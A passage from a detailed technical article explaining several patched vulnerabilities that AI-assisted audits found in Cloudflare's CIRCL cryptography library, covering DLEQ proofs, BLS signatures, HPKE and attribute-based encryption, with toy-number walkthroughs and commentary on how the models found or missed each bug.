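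Bug 6 is rather weak evidence for this. The two faults are a few lines apart in the same short function and affect the same coefficient, so a human reviewer might well have reported them together too. Combining them also does not obviously give an attacker anything more, since either fault alone can make the coefficient wrong.

Because the two faults were reported as one finding, a maintainer who read its title in zkSecurity's table, "Lagrange coefficients in int64", could reasonably have switched to larger integers, seen the overflow disappear and closed the report with the division fault still there. The finding also received only one severity rating (medium, from Cloudflare), although the faults occur under very different conditions. The overflow requires at least eleven signers in a group of 100, or 21 if they are the lowest-numbered members, while the division fault requires members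 1 and 3 of a group of three.

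## Discrete-logarithm equality proofs: two ways a false statement could be accepted

Bugs 2 and 4 could each make a verifier accept a proof of a false statement. Both are in `zk/qndleq`, a package for the kind of proof that can show a partial RSA signature is correct. CIRCL's threshold RSA omits these proofs, so the bugs do not affect it.

### What a DLEQ proof asserts

A DLEQ statement consists of four numbers, $g$, $g_x$, $h$ and $h_x$. It asserts that the same secret exponent $x$ links both pairs:

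$$g_x = g^x \quad\text{and}\quad h_x = h^x.$$

These are remainders after division by a large number $N$, as in RSA. The exponent is the "discrete logarithm" in the proof's name, and the proof does not reveal it.

In Shoup's scheme, each member attaches a DLEQ proof to their partial signature. A member's verification key is a public number $v$ raised to the power of that member's share. Nobody can practically work out the share from the key, but the proof shows that the member signed with the same share.

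DLEQ proofs are also used in protocols where a server applies its secret key to a client's input without seeing the input. The server uses the proof to show that it applied the right key. Cloudflare's *package dleq*, the separate elliptic-curve version, is compatible with one such protocol.

### How a verifier checks one

The proof follows the three steps common to many proof systems:

1. The prover picks a random number $r$ and calculates $g^r$ and $h^r$, the commitments.
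2. The prover receives a challenge, $c$.
3. The prover answers with $z = r + cx$.

The verifier then calculates $g^z / g_x^c$ and $h^z / h_x^c$. For an honest proof, these equal the two commitments, because the $cx$ in the exponent cancels.

Take the earlier toy statement, in which the exponent 3 turns 2 into 8 and 5 into 125, and ignore the remainders. If the prover picks $r = 4$, the commitments are $2^4 = 16$ and $5^4 = 625$. If the challenge is 2, the answer is $z = 4 + 2 \cdot 3 = 10$, and the verifier gets

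$$\frac{2^{10}}{8^2} = \frac{1024}{64} = 16 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{5^{10}}{125^2} = \frac{9{,}765{,}625}{15{,}625} = 625.$$

The answer alone does not reveal the exponent, since $z = 10$ also fits $r = 8$ and $x = 1$. CIRCL makes $r$ much longer than $N$ to hide the exponent thoroughly.

Now suppose the statement is false, with 25 in place of 125. The exponent is 3 for the first pair and 2 for the second, so $z$ would have to equal both $r_1 + 3c$ and $r_2 + 2c$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the exponents in the two commitments. As functions of $c$, these are straight lines with different slopes, so they cross at most once. Shoup's proof of soundness is essentially this argument, adapted to remainders. A cheating prover can answer at most one of a huge number of possible challenges, and has to fix the commitments before seeing the challenge.

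### Replacing the verifier's challenge with a hash

A verifier who picks the challenge has to be online to exchange messages with the prover. The Fiat–Shamir transformation removes this requirement by computing the challenge with a hash function, which turns any input into an unpredictable-looking number. The prover hashes the statement and the commitments to get $c$, then sends $c$ and $z$. The verifier recovers the commitments as before, hashes them with the statement, and accepts if the result is $c$.

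Both bugs are in Cloudflare's source file *qndleq.go*, where the hash covers six numbers: the four in the statement and the two commitments. The hash function is SHAKE256, whose output can be any length the programmer chooses.

The challenge has to be long because the transformation replaces a live verifier, who would catch a wrong guess, with a hash, which lets the prover retry in private and send only the attempt that works. In *Fiat-Shamir in the Wild* (2024), a survey of mistakes with the transformation, Nguyen, Ho and Biryukov warn that forgery can become very practical even if each attempt has only a one in $2^{32}$ chance of success. Shoup suggests 128 bits. At a billion attempts per second, $2^{128}$ attempts would take about $10^{22}$ years.

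The hash must also cover the whole statement. If it leaves out a part, a dishonest prover can change that part without changing the challenge. Dao, Miller and colleagues (2023) note that such omissions can break even Schnorr's discrete-logarithm proof. A DLEQ proof is essentially two Schnorr proofs with a shared challenge.

A subtler version of the same problem occurs when the hash covers everything, but two different statements are encoded as the same bytes. A better hash function doesn't help, because its input is identical in both cases. Nguyen and colleagues found this problem in several threshold-signature libraries, including one maintained by Binance. One library joined a list of numbers with a separator that could also occur inside the numbers, so different lists could produce the same string. In the affected libraries, a dishonest member could recover the group's private key from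 a single signature. Nguyen and colleagues' rule is that the hashed bytes must decode in only one way.

### Bug 2: the prover chose the length of the challenge

A proof in CIRCL contained the answer `Z`, the challenge `C` and `SecParam`, which set the length of the challenge in bits. The verification function read `SecParam` from the proof and calculated a challenge of that length. The prover supplies the proof, so a dishonest one could choose a very short challenge length and then guess the challenge.

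zkSecurity gives two examples. With a length of 8, forging a proof takes about 256 attempts. With a length of 1, the firm says, the challenge is a single bit and each attempt is a coin flip. The second example is slightly off, because the code rounded the length up to whole bytes. A request for one bit produced eight, so this case would also take about 256 attempts. A computer can make that many in a few seconds at most, so soundness is lost either way.

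The proof probably included the length field for convenience, since the verifier needs the prover's length to compute the same hash. But the length also determines how hard it is to deceive the verifier, so the verifier has to fix it in advance, like any other security parameter. zkSecurity calls this mistake a recurring pattern.

A careful developer could have avoided the problem by checking the field, which was public, before calling the verification function. The package had no function for sending proofs over a network, so a program could also have sent only `Z` and `C` and filled in the length itself. But developers would not have learned from the package's comments that such a precaution was necessary.

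The effect of a forged proof depends on the program that relies on it. In Shoup's scheme, the proofs' soundness stops corrupted members from blocking a signature, while protection against forged signatures depends on the proofs revealing nothing about the shares. In a program that used CIRCL's proofs for this purpose, forged proofs would therefore have let corrupted members block signatures, but not forge them.

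Cloudflare removed `SecParam` from the proof and made the challenge length an argument of the verification function, so the prover can no longer choose it. If a verifier requires 128 bits, a proof built around an 8-bit challenge now fails, because the verifier calculates a much longer hash that doesn't match the challenge. Existing programs that call the function will not compile with the new version until their developers supply a length, and developers can still choose one that is too short.

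### Bug 4: a minus sign that disappeared twice

With Bug 4, an honest proof of a true statement could also pass as a proof of a false one in which $g_x$ was negated, so no forged proof was needed.

The first reason is that an even power removes a minus sign. In the toy proof above, the challenge was 2. Replace 8 with −8, and the verifier gets the same commitment as before:

$$\frac{2^{10}}{(-8)^2} = \frac{1024}{64} = 16.$$

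The new statement is false, since no power of 2 is −8. It is also false modulo $N$, at least for the kind of $N$ that Shoup's scheme uses. CIRCL's package works with numbers that are squares modulo $N$, and every power of a square is a square. Shoup points out that −1 is not a square, so $-g_x$ is not a square either and cannot be a power of $g$.

The hash covers $g_x$, so the substitution should have changed the challenge. But before hashing, CIRCL converted the numbers to bytes with Go's `big.Int.FillBytes`, which writes only the absolute value. So 8 and −8 became the same bytes, and the verifier calculated the same challenge for both statements.

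With an odd challenge, the substitution fails because an odd power keeps the minus sign, so the verifier gets −16 instead of 16. As a remainder this is $N - 16$, which changes the hash. The challenge is even about half the time, so about half of all honest proofs could also be accepted for the false statement. According to zkSecurity, an attacker would not need to know $x$ or alter the proof.

However, the attack would work only against a program that accepts numbers in a form that can include a minus sign. A program that reads the statement as plain bytes and converts them with Go's usual function always gets zero or a positive number.

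`FillBytes` behaved as designed. Like the older `Bytes` function in *math/big*, Go's package for large numbers, it returns the absolute value, but with a fixed length. Go's own code uses it to store elliptic-curve private keys, which are never negative. When developers discussed adding it to *math/big*, one wrote, "I'm a little unsettled by the absolute value thing". Go's documentation warns that `big.Int` is not well suited to cryptography, but only because of timing leaks and the complexity of the code.

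The fixed length was a good choice for hashing because it makes clear where one number ends and the next begins. CIRCL therefore did not have the separator problem that Nguyen and colleagues describe, but its encoding was ambiguous about a number's sign.

To fix the bug, Cloudflare added a check, `checkBounds`, to the challenge calculation. Every input must now be greater than 0 and less than $N$. With $N = 77$, for example, −8, 69 and 146 all represent the same remainder, but only 69 is in the permitted range. The code rejects −8, and 69 produces different bytes from 8. Cloudflare could instead have added the sign to the hash, but that would still have left several ways to write the same remainder.

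### How hard the bugs were to find

Both flaws are as old as the package, which had been public for a little over two years at the time of the report. Cloudflare's *Adding DLEQ proof for Qn, the subgroup of squares in (Z/nZ)*, an early draft, already had `SecParam` in the proof and `FillBytes` in the hash. The draft also included a helper, evidently meant to prevent data loss, that stopped the program if the hash function failed to take in every byte, but the sign was lost one step before that check.

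The tests were unlikely to find either flaw. Debian's *qndleq_test.go*, a copy of the tests in version 1.6.1, generates 256 honest proofs with a length of 128 and checks that the verifier accepts them all. No test checks that it rejects a false statement. Even a test that put a random wrong number in the statement would have passed, because the old code correctly rejected such statements. A test would have needed a short challenge to expose bug 2 and a negative number to expose bug 4.

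Bug 2 is much easier for a human or AI reviewer to spot. The definition of the proof includes `SecParam`, and the verification function reads it from there, so a reviewer who knows that provers must not set security parameters can see the problem without any mathematics. The audit checklist in Cantina's *The 2026 guide to securing ZKPs* (zero-knowledge proofs) would lead to the bug fairly directly, since it has auditors list every Fiat–Shamir challenge and trace the prover-controlled values behind it.

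zkSecurity considers bug 4 the subtlest and "most interesting" of the seven. Its argument is that the AI had to combine an algebraic identity with a detail of how Go writes numbers, and that neither is wrong on its own. This is true of the algebra, which is just a fact about even powers. It is too generous to the encoding. By the rule that hashed data must have only one possible decoding, dropping the sign was already a mistake, and the survey by Nguyen and colleagues lists ambiguous encoding as a known type of error. A reviewer who applied the rule could have flagged `FillBytes` without thinking about even powers at all. The two relevant functions are also next to each other in a file of 133 lines, so the AI did not have to search far.

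A report that described only the encoding would have been weak, because showing that a false statement could be accepted requires the algebra. Cloudflare rated both bugs low severity, partly because bug 4 is complicated to exploit, but that rating reflects danger, not how hard bug 4 was to find. Bug 4 is probably the best example among the first six of a model connecting two different kinds of fact, in this case the encoding and the algebra.

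It is less clear how the model made the connection, because zkSecurity has not published the model's reasoning about this bug. If the firm's unpublished skills included a warning about ambiguous encodings, they may have given the model part of the answer.

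## BLS signatures: a missing check, and a second flaw found by Anthropic's model

Bug 3 could let one person forge a combined signature that appeared to come from two people. Cloudflare had left out the first step of the specification's two-step procedure in `sign/bls`, CIRCL's package for BLS signatures. A separate AI scan by Anthropic then found another flaw in the same package, which was easier to exploit and is not one of zkSecurity's seven.

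### How BLS signatures work

BLS signatures are named after Dan Boneh, Ben Lynn and Hovav Shacham, who published the scheme in 2001. Blockchains use them when many computers vote on the next block, because one short combined signature can stand for all the votes.

The specification, *BLS Signatures* (Boneh, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), is a draft from the Internet Research Task Force (IRTF), a research body that works alongside the internet's main standards organization. Its latest version came out on 6 July, the day before zkSecurity's report. One of the seven authors works at Cloudflare.

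The scheme uses points on an elliptic curve. Adding two points gives another point, and adding a point $P$ to itself $x$ times gives $xP$. This is quick to calculate, but nobody knows a practical way to work back from $xP$ to $x$. A signer's secret key is a number $x$, and the public key is $xP$, where $P$ is a fixed point that everyone knows. To sign a message $m$, the signer hashes it to a point $H(m)$ and multiplies by the secret key:

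$$\sigma = x\,H(m).$$

The verifier has to check this without knowing $x$, and does so with a pairing. This is a function $e$ that takes two points and has the property

$$e(aU, bV) = e(U, V)^{ab}.$$

The verifier accepts the signature if $e(H(m), xP) = e(\sigma, P)$. For a genuine signature, both sides equal $e(H(m), P)^x$.

A toy version uses ordinary numbers instead of points, with $e(U,V) = 2^{UV}$ and $P = 3$. It is insecure because anyone can recover the secret key $x$ by division, but the algebra is the same. A signer with secret key 4 has public key $4 \cdot 3 = 12$. If the message hashes to 2, the signature is $4 \cdot 2 = 8$, and the check succeeds because $2 \cdot 12$ and $8 \cdot 3$ are both 24.

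To combine signatures, anyone can simply add them up. If $S$ is the sum, the verifier checks

$$e(H(m_1), pk_1) \cdots e(H(m_n), pk_n) = e(S, P),$$

where $pk_i$ is the public key of signer $i$. Suppose a second signer has secret key 5 and public key 15, and signs a message that hashes to 7. That signature is 35, so the combined signature is $8 + 35 = 43$. The left side is $2^{24} \cdot 2^{105} = 2^{129}$, and so is the right side, since $43 \cdot 3 = 129$.

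Combining signatures also reduces the number of pairings, which are slow. Boneh and colleagues put the time to verify one BLS signature at about 2.7 milliseconds, compared with 0.08 for ECDSA, a widely used alternative. Verifying a thousand BLS signatures separately takes 2,000 pairings, but verifying them together takes 1,001. If all the signers signed the same message, the verifier can add up their public keys first and needs only two pairings.

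### The rogue-key problem

That last shortcut works because, when everyone signs the same message, the check depends only on the sum of the public keys. This is a problem if one participant can choose a key after seeing everyone else's keys.

Suppose an attacker picks a number $a$ and registers the public key $aP - pk_v$, where $pk_v$ is the victim's public key. When the two keys are added, the victim's key cancels out, leaving $aP$. The attacker knows $a$, so they can calculate $a\,H(m)$, which passes as a combined signature from the attacker and the victim. In the toy version, the victim's key is 12. With $a = 10$, the attacker registers $30 - 12 = 18$. If the message hashes to 2, the forged signature is $10 \cdot 2 = 20$, and the check succeeds because $2 \cdot 12 + 2 \cdot 18$ and $20 \cdot 3$ are both 60.

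The attacker does not learn the victim's secret key. With real elliptic-curve points, the attacker does not know the rogue key's secret key either, so they cannot use the rogue key to sign anything alone.

The forgery fails if the two messages are different. The secret behind the rogue key is $a - x$, where $x$ is the victim's secret. A valid combined signature on messages that hash to $H_1$ and $H_2$ would be

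$$x H_1 + (a - x) H_2 = x(H_1 - H_2) + a H_2.$$

When $H_1 = H_2$, the term with $x$ disappears. Otherwise the attacker has to multiply a point by $x$, which only the victim can do. This is just the intuition, but Boneh and colleagues cite a 2003 proof that combined signatures on distinct messages are secure.

### Three ways to prevent it

Boneh and colleagues define three versions of the scheme, each with its own defence against rogue keys.

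In the basic scheme, the verification function rejects any batch in which two messages are equal. This rule is simple, but it prevents a group from combining its signatures on the same message, such as a vote for a particular block.

In the second version, message augmentation, each signer puts their public key in front of the message before signing, so two people who approve the same text sign different messages. A group can use this to sign a shared statement, but verification still takes one pairing per signer plus one for the combined signature.

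The third version requires a proof of possession, which shows that a signer knows the secret behind their public key. The signer signs their own public key, using a separate hash function so that the result cannot double as an ordinary signature. Someone with a rogue key cannot produce this proof. Once a verifier has checked everyone's proofs, it can safely add up the keys and verify the combined signature on a shared message with two pairings. Docs.rs' *multi pop aggregator.rs*, a source file from a Rust library, recommends this for votes but not for blockchain accounts, where people sign different messages and the proofs do not speed anything up.

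The three versions also divide the work differently between the library and the calling program. With proofs of possession, Boneh and colleagues require the caller to check the proofs before using the fast verification function. In the basic scheme, they put the check for equal messages inside the verification function, so the caller doesn't have to do anything.

### Bug 3: CIRCL did not compare the messages

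CIRCL offers only the basic scheme. Before the fix, the function `VerifyAggregate` in version 1.6.1 of Cloudflare's *bls.go* checked that there were as many keys as messages and at least one of each, confirmed that every public key was valid, and then tested the pairing equation. It did not check whether any two messages were equal. Validating the keys did not catch rogue keys, because a rogue key is an ordinary point on the curve.

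zkSecurity says this left the requirement to the caller. But Cloudflare had not told callers about it. The comment on the function says only that the two lists must have equal size and at least one element, and Cloudflare's *package bls*, the public documentation, repeats that comment without adding a warning. The documentation does link to the IRTF draft. A developer who followed the link would have read that the verification function enforces the rule, and might reasonably have assumed that CIRCL's did.

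CIRCL also had no functions for creating or checking proofs of possession, which zkSecurity says made the missing check more dangerous. Developers could not have built the draft's version of the proof from CIRCL's signing function, because that function always uses the same hash function and the proof needs a different one.

The bug put at risk programs that let people register their own keys and treated a combined signature on one message as evidence that every listed person had signed it. If a payment needed approval from two people, for example, one of them might have been able to forge the approval of both. The attack did not work against programs that verified each signature separately or accepted only keys that a trusted administrator had generated properly.

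Cloudflare's fix makes `VerifyAggregate` reject any batch with duplicated messages, as the draft requires. Other libraries have the same check. OCaml's `bls12-381` package, for instance, raises an error if the messages are not distinct, and quotes the rule from version 4 of the draft. The rule is also in the current version 7, so it was almost certainly in version 5, which CIRCL's documentation cites.

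The fix also affects honest users. If ten people sign the same statement and a program combines their signatures, CIRCL now rejects the result, even if the program has already made sure that none of the keys is rogue. The program can get around this with message augmentation, by putting each signer's public key in front of the message before it calls CIRCL. But the signers would have to sign again, because their old signatures cover the statement without the key.

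### Why the AI rated it medium

Opus 4.6 with skills noticed the missing check and correctly named the rogue-key attack, but rated the bug as medium severity. According to zkSecurity, the model treated the basic scheme's requirement that the caller ensure messages are distinct as a mitigation. zkSecurity disagreed and reported the bug as critical, and Cloudflare settled on high.

The model's premise was wrong, because the draft assigns this check to the verification function. zkSecurity does not point this out, and its account also describes the requirement as the caller's responsibility under the basic scheme's "contract". Even a correct premise would have been a poor reason to lower the rating, because callers who don't know about the requirement are unlikely to meet it.

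zkSecurity says it does not know why the model reasoned this way. Perhaps the model saw that CIRCL had no check and inferred that callers must be expected to do it. Or it may have mixed up the basic scheme with proofs of possession, where callers do have a duty of this kind. Either mistake would have been easy to correct by reading the relevant page of the draft, so this particular error does not seem to come from the general difficulty of guessing how other programs use a library.

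### Anthropic's finding in the same package

Anthropic uses its Claude models to look for security flaws in open-source software and reports them to the maintainers. On 16 April 2026, one of its researchers sent Cloudflare a report about `sign/bls`. Cloudflare acknowledged the report the same day and released a patch on 21 June. Anthropic published its public record of the finding, *ANT-2026-7R9KHDAS*, on 17 August, almost six weeks after zkSecurity's report.

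The flaw made CIRCL accept certain signatures as valid for any message, under any honestly generated public key. A BLS signature is a point on the curve, and an honest signer would not produce a degenerate one. CIRCL checked public keys for degenerate points, but its verification functions did not check signatures for them.

The missing check alone would have been harmless, because the pairing equation should fail for such a signature. However, a shared arithmetic routine mishandled the degenerate point without reporting an error, so the equation held.

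The flaw Anthropic found was easier to exploit than bug 3, which required the attacker to register a key and affected only combined signatures on the same message. An attacker needed no key to exploit the second flaw, which affected single signatures as well as combined ones. Claude rated it critical. The record includes no rating from Cloudflare.

The flaw affected only one of the package's two configurations, the one with short signatures. In BLS, either the signatures or the public keys can be short (48 bytes), and the other is then twice as long. Boneh and colleagues recommend short keys for programs that combine signatures, so programs that followed this advice were not vulnerable.

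The researcher sent Cloudflare two patches. One rejected the degenerate point during verification, and the other corrected the arithmetic routine, which other code might also call with untrusted points. Anthropic's record links to a commit, `846a67b`, but not to a published security advisory, and as of 2 November, Anthropic (2026) listed no public advisories for CIRCL. Tools that warn developers about published advisories may therefore miss this flaw. Developers who want to know whether their copy of CIRCL is safe would need to check for eight commits, including this one.

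The researcher told Cloudflare in a letter that a language model had found the bug. The researcher had confirmed it with a short program whose output was easy to interpret, and was very sure it was real, but described the technical explanation as "somewhat beyond me" despite having a degree in mathematics. The letter presented the patches as Claude's advice. They stopped the test program from succeeding, but a test like this is good evidence that a signature flaw exists and weaker evidence that a patch has dealt with every way of triggering it. Cloudflare's developers therefore still had to understand the cause themselves.

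### What the first audit did not report

The researcher tested the patches on CIRCL at commit `9798df7`, the commit that fixed bug 3. Cloudflare must therefore have fixed it by mid-April, almost twelve weeks before zkSecurity published the bug. That fix to `VerifyAggregate` left the second flaw in place.

Version 1.6.1, from April 2025, already lacked the check on signatures, so the flaw was very probably there when zkSecurity's models first scanned the package. Opus 4.6 found bug 3 in this function, but the second flaw is not among the seven that zkSecurity reported. The seven therefore did not include every serious bug that AI could find in CIRCL at the time.

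It is unknown whether any of zkSecurity's models noticed the flaw, because one of the firm's unpublished candidate findings could have described it. zkao may not have had a chance to find the flaw, because zkSecurity ran zkao last, on an unstated date that could have been after the June patch.

If the models did miss the flaw, part of the reason may be that zkSecurity usually gives each helper agent one folder. The missing check was in `sign/bls`, but the faulty arithmetic was in `ecc/bls12381`, so a helper that read only the first folder would have seen an omission that looked harmless. Comparing the code with the IRTF draft would not have exposed the flaw either, because the draft does not require verifiers to reject this point in a signature. Bug 3 was much easier to find, because the whole fault was in one function and the draft explicitly includes the missing rule.

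In Chaliasos and Pham's experience, repeated runs with the same model and a similar prompt find roughly the same bugs, and finding others takes a different harness. Anthropic's result fits this explanation, but it is hard to say how much the harness contributed, because the record credits only "Claude" without naming the version, and Anthropic may also have used a stronger model.

The same scan produced four other CIRCL findings, which the researcher called less severe. Nobody had yet checked them by hand, and the researcher let Cloudflare choose whether to receive them immediately or after validation. The record does not show what they were or which option Cloudflare chose. Some could be the same as bugs zkSecurity reported. The HPKE bug, for example, duplicated someone else's report, but there is no evidence that the report came from Anthropic.

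CIRCL had at least eight real bugs, of which zkSecurity reported seven, so the recall of its published results was at most about 88%. If Anthropic's four other findings were all real and new, recall was at most seven out of twelve, or about 58%.

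## HPKE: a Go switch statement that skipped the check for a missing shared key

In bug 5, a punctuation mistake kept CIRCL's check for a missing pre-shared key from running in two of HPKE's four modes. A program could ask for encryption with a pre-shared key, supply no key, and get no error message.

### How HPKE works

Hybrid Public Key Encryption (HPKE) lets someone encrypt a message of any length to a person whose public key they know. Public-key operations are slow, so HPKE uses them only to agree on a secret. It then derives a key from that secret and encrypts the message with a fast conventional cipher. The name "hybrid" refers to this combination.

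In *HPKE*, Cloudflare's 2022 introduction to the standard, Wood explains the public-key part with a Diffie–Hellman exchange. A toy version starts from the number 2 and ignores remainders. The recipient's private key is 3, so the public key is $2^3 = 8$. The sender picks a random number, say 4, and sends $2^4 = 16$ along with the encrypted message. The sender calculates $8^4$, the recipient calculates $16^3$, and both get the shared secret, 4,096. An eavesdropper sees 8 and 16, but with numbers of realistic size, nobody knows a practical way to calculate the secret from them.

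This exchange does not identify the sender, because anyone who knows the public key can pick a number and send a message. Barnes, Bhargavan and colleagues, in *RFC 9180*, the specification of HPKE, therefore define four modes:

- Base mode encrypts to the recipient's public key and does not authenticate the sender.
- Pre-shared-key mode also requires a secret key that the sender and recipient agreed on earlier.
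- Authenticated mode instead requires the sender to have the private key that matches a public key the recipient knows.
- The combined mode requires both the pre-shared key and the sender's private key.

### What a pre-shared key adds

HPKE mixes the pre-shared key into the calculation of the encryption key. Slightly simplified, the calculation is

$$\text{secret} = \text{Extract}(\text{shared secret},\ \text{pre-shared key})$$

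$$\text{key} = \text{Expand}(\text{secret},\ \text{mode},\ \text{key identifier},\ \text{info}).$$

Extract and Expand are built from a hash function, so changing any input gives an unrelated result. The key identifier labels the pre-shared key for recipients who have several. "Info" is optional text from the application. Base mode uses the same formulas with an empty pre-shared key and an empty identifier.

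If the sender and recipient use different pre-shared keys, they get different encryption keys and decryption fails. A recipient who can decrypt a message therefore knows that the sender had the same pre-shared key.

The pre-shared key also adds a second layer of secrecy. In base mode, an attacker who gets the recipient's private key can read every message encrypted to it, including any recorded years earlier. In pre-shared-key mode, the attacker needs both keys. Barnes and colleagues point out that this could help against quantum computers, because even if one broke the public-key part of HPKE, messages would stay secret as long as the pre-shared key did.

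These benefits depend on having a good key. RFC 9180 requires at least 32 bytes of randomness and warns against using an ordinary password, since HPKE does nothing to slow down someone who tries likely passwords one after another. A library has no reliable way to measure how random a key is, but it can easily tell whether the caller supplied one. The specification includes a function for this, `VerifyPSKInputs`, which applies three rules before HPKE derives any keys:

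1. The pre-shared key and its identifier must appear together or not at all.
2. Base and authenticated modes must reject a pre-shared key, because they do not use one.
3. Pre-shared-key mode and the combined mode must reject a missing key.

CIRCL enforced rule 1 in every mode, but it enforced rules 2 and 3 in only one mode each.

The missing-key rule also matters for the mathematical argument that HPKE is secure. *The Pre-Shared Key Modes of HPKE* (Alwen, Janneck and colleagues, 2023) analyses the two modes that use a pre-shared key, assuming that the sender and recipient both have one. The analysis therefore doesn't cover a program that runs these modes without a key.

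### Why two modes skipped the check

RFC 9180 gives the rules in Python-like pseudocode, which checks whether a mode needs a pre-shared key by testing whether the mode is in the list `[mode_psk, mode_auth_psk]`. Go has no `in` operator for lists, so Cloudflare's developers used a `switch` statement. They evidently worked closely from the specification, because the error messages in *util.go*, the file with the check, are almost word for word the same as the RFC's.

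A Go `switch` statement compares a value with a series of case labels in order and takes the first one equal to it (Golang Mastery's *Conditional*, a course page that reproduces the Go specification). A single case can list several values, separated by commas (Go Wiki's *Switch*).

In CIRCL, the two labels had vertical bars instead of commas:

- `case modeBase | modeAuth:`
- `case modePSK | modeAuthPSK:`

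In Go, the vertical bar in the first label means bitwise OR, which combines two numbers into one that has a 1 in every binary position where at least one of them has a 1. A person would naturally read the label as "base mode or authenticated mode", which is what the bar would mean in the equivalent statement in Rust or Python.

Base mode has the value 0, or 00 in binary, and authenticated mode has the value 2, or 10. Combining 00 and 10 gives 10, so the first label was simply the number 2. Pre-shared-key mode is 01 and the combined mode is 11, which together give 11, so the second label was the number 3. The four modes therefore behaved as follows:

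| Value | Binary | Mode | What the check should reject | Matching label | Did the check run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 00 | Base | An unneeded key | None | No |
| 1 | 01 | Pre-shared key | A missing key | None | No |
| 2 | 10 | Authenticated | An unneeded key | First (equals 2) | Yes |
| 3 | 11 | Combined | A missing key | Second (equals 3) | Yes |

Pre-shared-key mode matched neither case label in the `switch`, so the check for a missing key never ran. The `switch` had no default case, and the function reported success.

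The table shows that base mode skipped its check too. zkSecurity does not discuss the effect, which was probably small. The base-mode setup function in Cloudflare's *hpke.go* has no parameter for a pre-shared key, so a caller could not supply one by mistake. But the object that represents a sender keeps its last pre-shared key, and switching to base mode does not clear it. If a program reused the object this way, CIRCL would have mixed the old key into the new message, and a recipient using base mode in the usual way could not have decrypted it. A working check would have returned an error to the sender instead.

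### Why the mistake was easy to miss

zkSecurity calls the bug "almost a language-level trap". The labels are valid Go, so the compiler accepted them. Programmers often use bitwise OR to combine several yes-or-no settings in one number, so a label with a vertical bar can be intentional.

Cloudflare's developers used the correct syntax in another file of the same package, `hpke.go`, where they needed to treat the modes in pairs and wrote `case modeBase, modePSK:`, with a comma. So at least one person working on the package knew the syntax, and a reviewer who compared the two files could have noticed the difference.

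Tests with valid inputs would not have exposed the bug, because CIRCL derived the correct keys whenever the caller supplied what the mode required. According to Wood, HPKE's designers tested independent implementations against each other from the first draft, and several library maintainers checked every revision of the specification. This is a good way to find an implementation that calculates a different key from the others, but it is much less likely to find one that accepts an input it should reject, unless someone leaves out the key and expects an error.

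A default case that returned an error would have revealed the mistake almost immediately. Base mode matched neither label, so every use of it would have failed, even in the simplest test.

### What a missing key changed

The bug affected programs that chose pre-shared-key mode and supplied neither a key nor an identifier. If only one of the two was missing, rule 1 still produced an error.

Suppose a company sets up two services to exchange messages in this mode, but a configuration mistake prevents both from loading the pre-shared key. The services should not start the exchange. With the bug, both would calculate the same encryption keys from an empty pre-shared key, so messages would go through normally and the company would have no obvious reason to suspect a problem. zkSecurity wrote that the bug "silently drops the authentication precondition".

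If just one service had lost the key, the company would probably have noticed, since the two services would have calculated different encryption keys and decryption would have failed.

Even when both keys were missing, HPKE still encrypted the messages to the recipient's public key. Cloudflare's code runs the same public-key step in pre-shared-key mode as in base mode and uses the resulting shared secret to derive the encryption key, so an eavesdropper without the recipient's private key could not read the messages.

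The company would have lost both benefits of the pre-shared key. The recipient could not have told whether a message came from someone who held the key, and an attacker would have needed only the recipient's private key to read the messages. The protection would have been about the same as in base mode, which is adequate for many purposes but less than the company had asked for.

The bug could do harm only if a program failed to supply the key in this mode, a mistake the missing check should have caught. An outsider could not remove the key from a properly configured program, because the program itself passes the key to CIRCL. Programs that used only the authenticated or combined mode were also safe. zkSecurity does not name any program that ran without its key. The AI and Cloudflare both rated the bug medium.

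### The fix

Cloudflare replaced the vertical bars with commas, so the second label became `case modePSK, modeAuthPSK:`. Each label now covers two modes, and the check runs in all four.

A program that has been running without its pre-shared key will get an error after its developers upgrade CIRCL. The error is correct, though it may look like a fault in the new version, and the developers need to supply the key. Switching to base mode would also remove the error but would not provide the protection they originally wanted.

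Switching to base mode also would not let the developers read messages they had stored while the key was missing. HPKE includes the mode number in the key calculation, so base mode produces a different encryption key even when all other inputs are the same. The corrected pre-shared-key mode does not run without a key, so the developers would probably need the old version of CIRCL to recover those messages.

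The next version of the standard may make this mistake less likely. *Hybrid Public Key Encryption* (Barnes, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2026), a July draft meant to replace RFC 9180, drops the authenticated and combined modes. It keeps base mode and pre-shared-key mode, the two in which CIRCL's check did not run. Each rule about the pre-shared key then applies to only one mode, so programmers don't need to group two modes in one case of a switch statement.

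That simplification may not last for everyone. The draft is a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the internet's main standards organization, and a separate proposal to the IETF would restore the combined mode as an extension, which would again require a change to `VerifyPSKInputs`. The extension would let programs use a secret from a post-quantum algorithm as the pre-shared key while keeping the older method of authenticating the sender. Without that key, such a program would lose its protection against quantum computers, so the check would be especially important.

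### The duplicate report

zkSecurity says Cloudflare confirmed the bug "as a duplicate", so the flaw was real but someone else had already reported it. The label does not suggest that the later reporter copied anything, since reports usually stay private until the company has fixed the problem, and two researchers can easily find the same flaw without knowing about each other.

zkSecurity does not say who reported the bug first, when they did so, or whether they used AI. Cloudflare may already have been preparing the fix when the firm's report arrived. The earlier report does show that zkSecurity was not the only one to find the bug, and if it also came from someone using AI, it would be one of many cases in which AI users have reported the same flaw.

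This was the only one of the seven bugs that GPT-5.3 found on its own. zkSecurity does not explain why the model found it, or say whether Opus 4.6 examined the same lines and classified them as correct.

A model that read one folder at a time had all the code it needed to find the bug, because the faulty labels and the four mode values were in two short files in the same folder. Finding it took no knowledge of elliptic curves or proof systems, but the model did have to work out what the labels meant in Go rather than rely on how they looked. One example is not enough to show that GPT-5.3 was generally better at this than Opus.

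## Attribute-based encryption: the critical bug that let any key decrypt

Bug 7 let anyone who held a decryption key read messages whose access policy excluded them. It was in `abe/cpabe/tkn20`, CIRCL's package for ciphertext-policy attribute-based encryption (CP-ABE). The cause was a single line that stored a result in the wrong variable.

### How CP-ABE controls access

With ordinary public-key encryption, the sender chooses the recipients and encrypts the message to each one's public key. With CP-ABE, the sender writes a policy, and anyone whose attributes satisfy it can decrypt. zkSecurity gives this example:

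`(location: usa AND department: finance) OR (role: admin)`

Suppose a company encrypts a file under this policy and sends it to all its staff. Alice works in finance in the United States, so she can read it. Bob works in Germany, but he can read it because he is an administrator. Carol is an engineer in the United States. She meets only half of the AND condition and is not an administrator, so she should not be able to read it.

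A central authority publishes one public key, which anyone can use to encrypt, and keeps a master secret key. It uses the master key to generate a decryption key for each member of staff, based on that person's attributes. No server then has to approve each attempt to open a file, because the encryption itself is supposed to keep Carol out.

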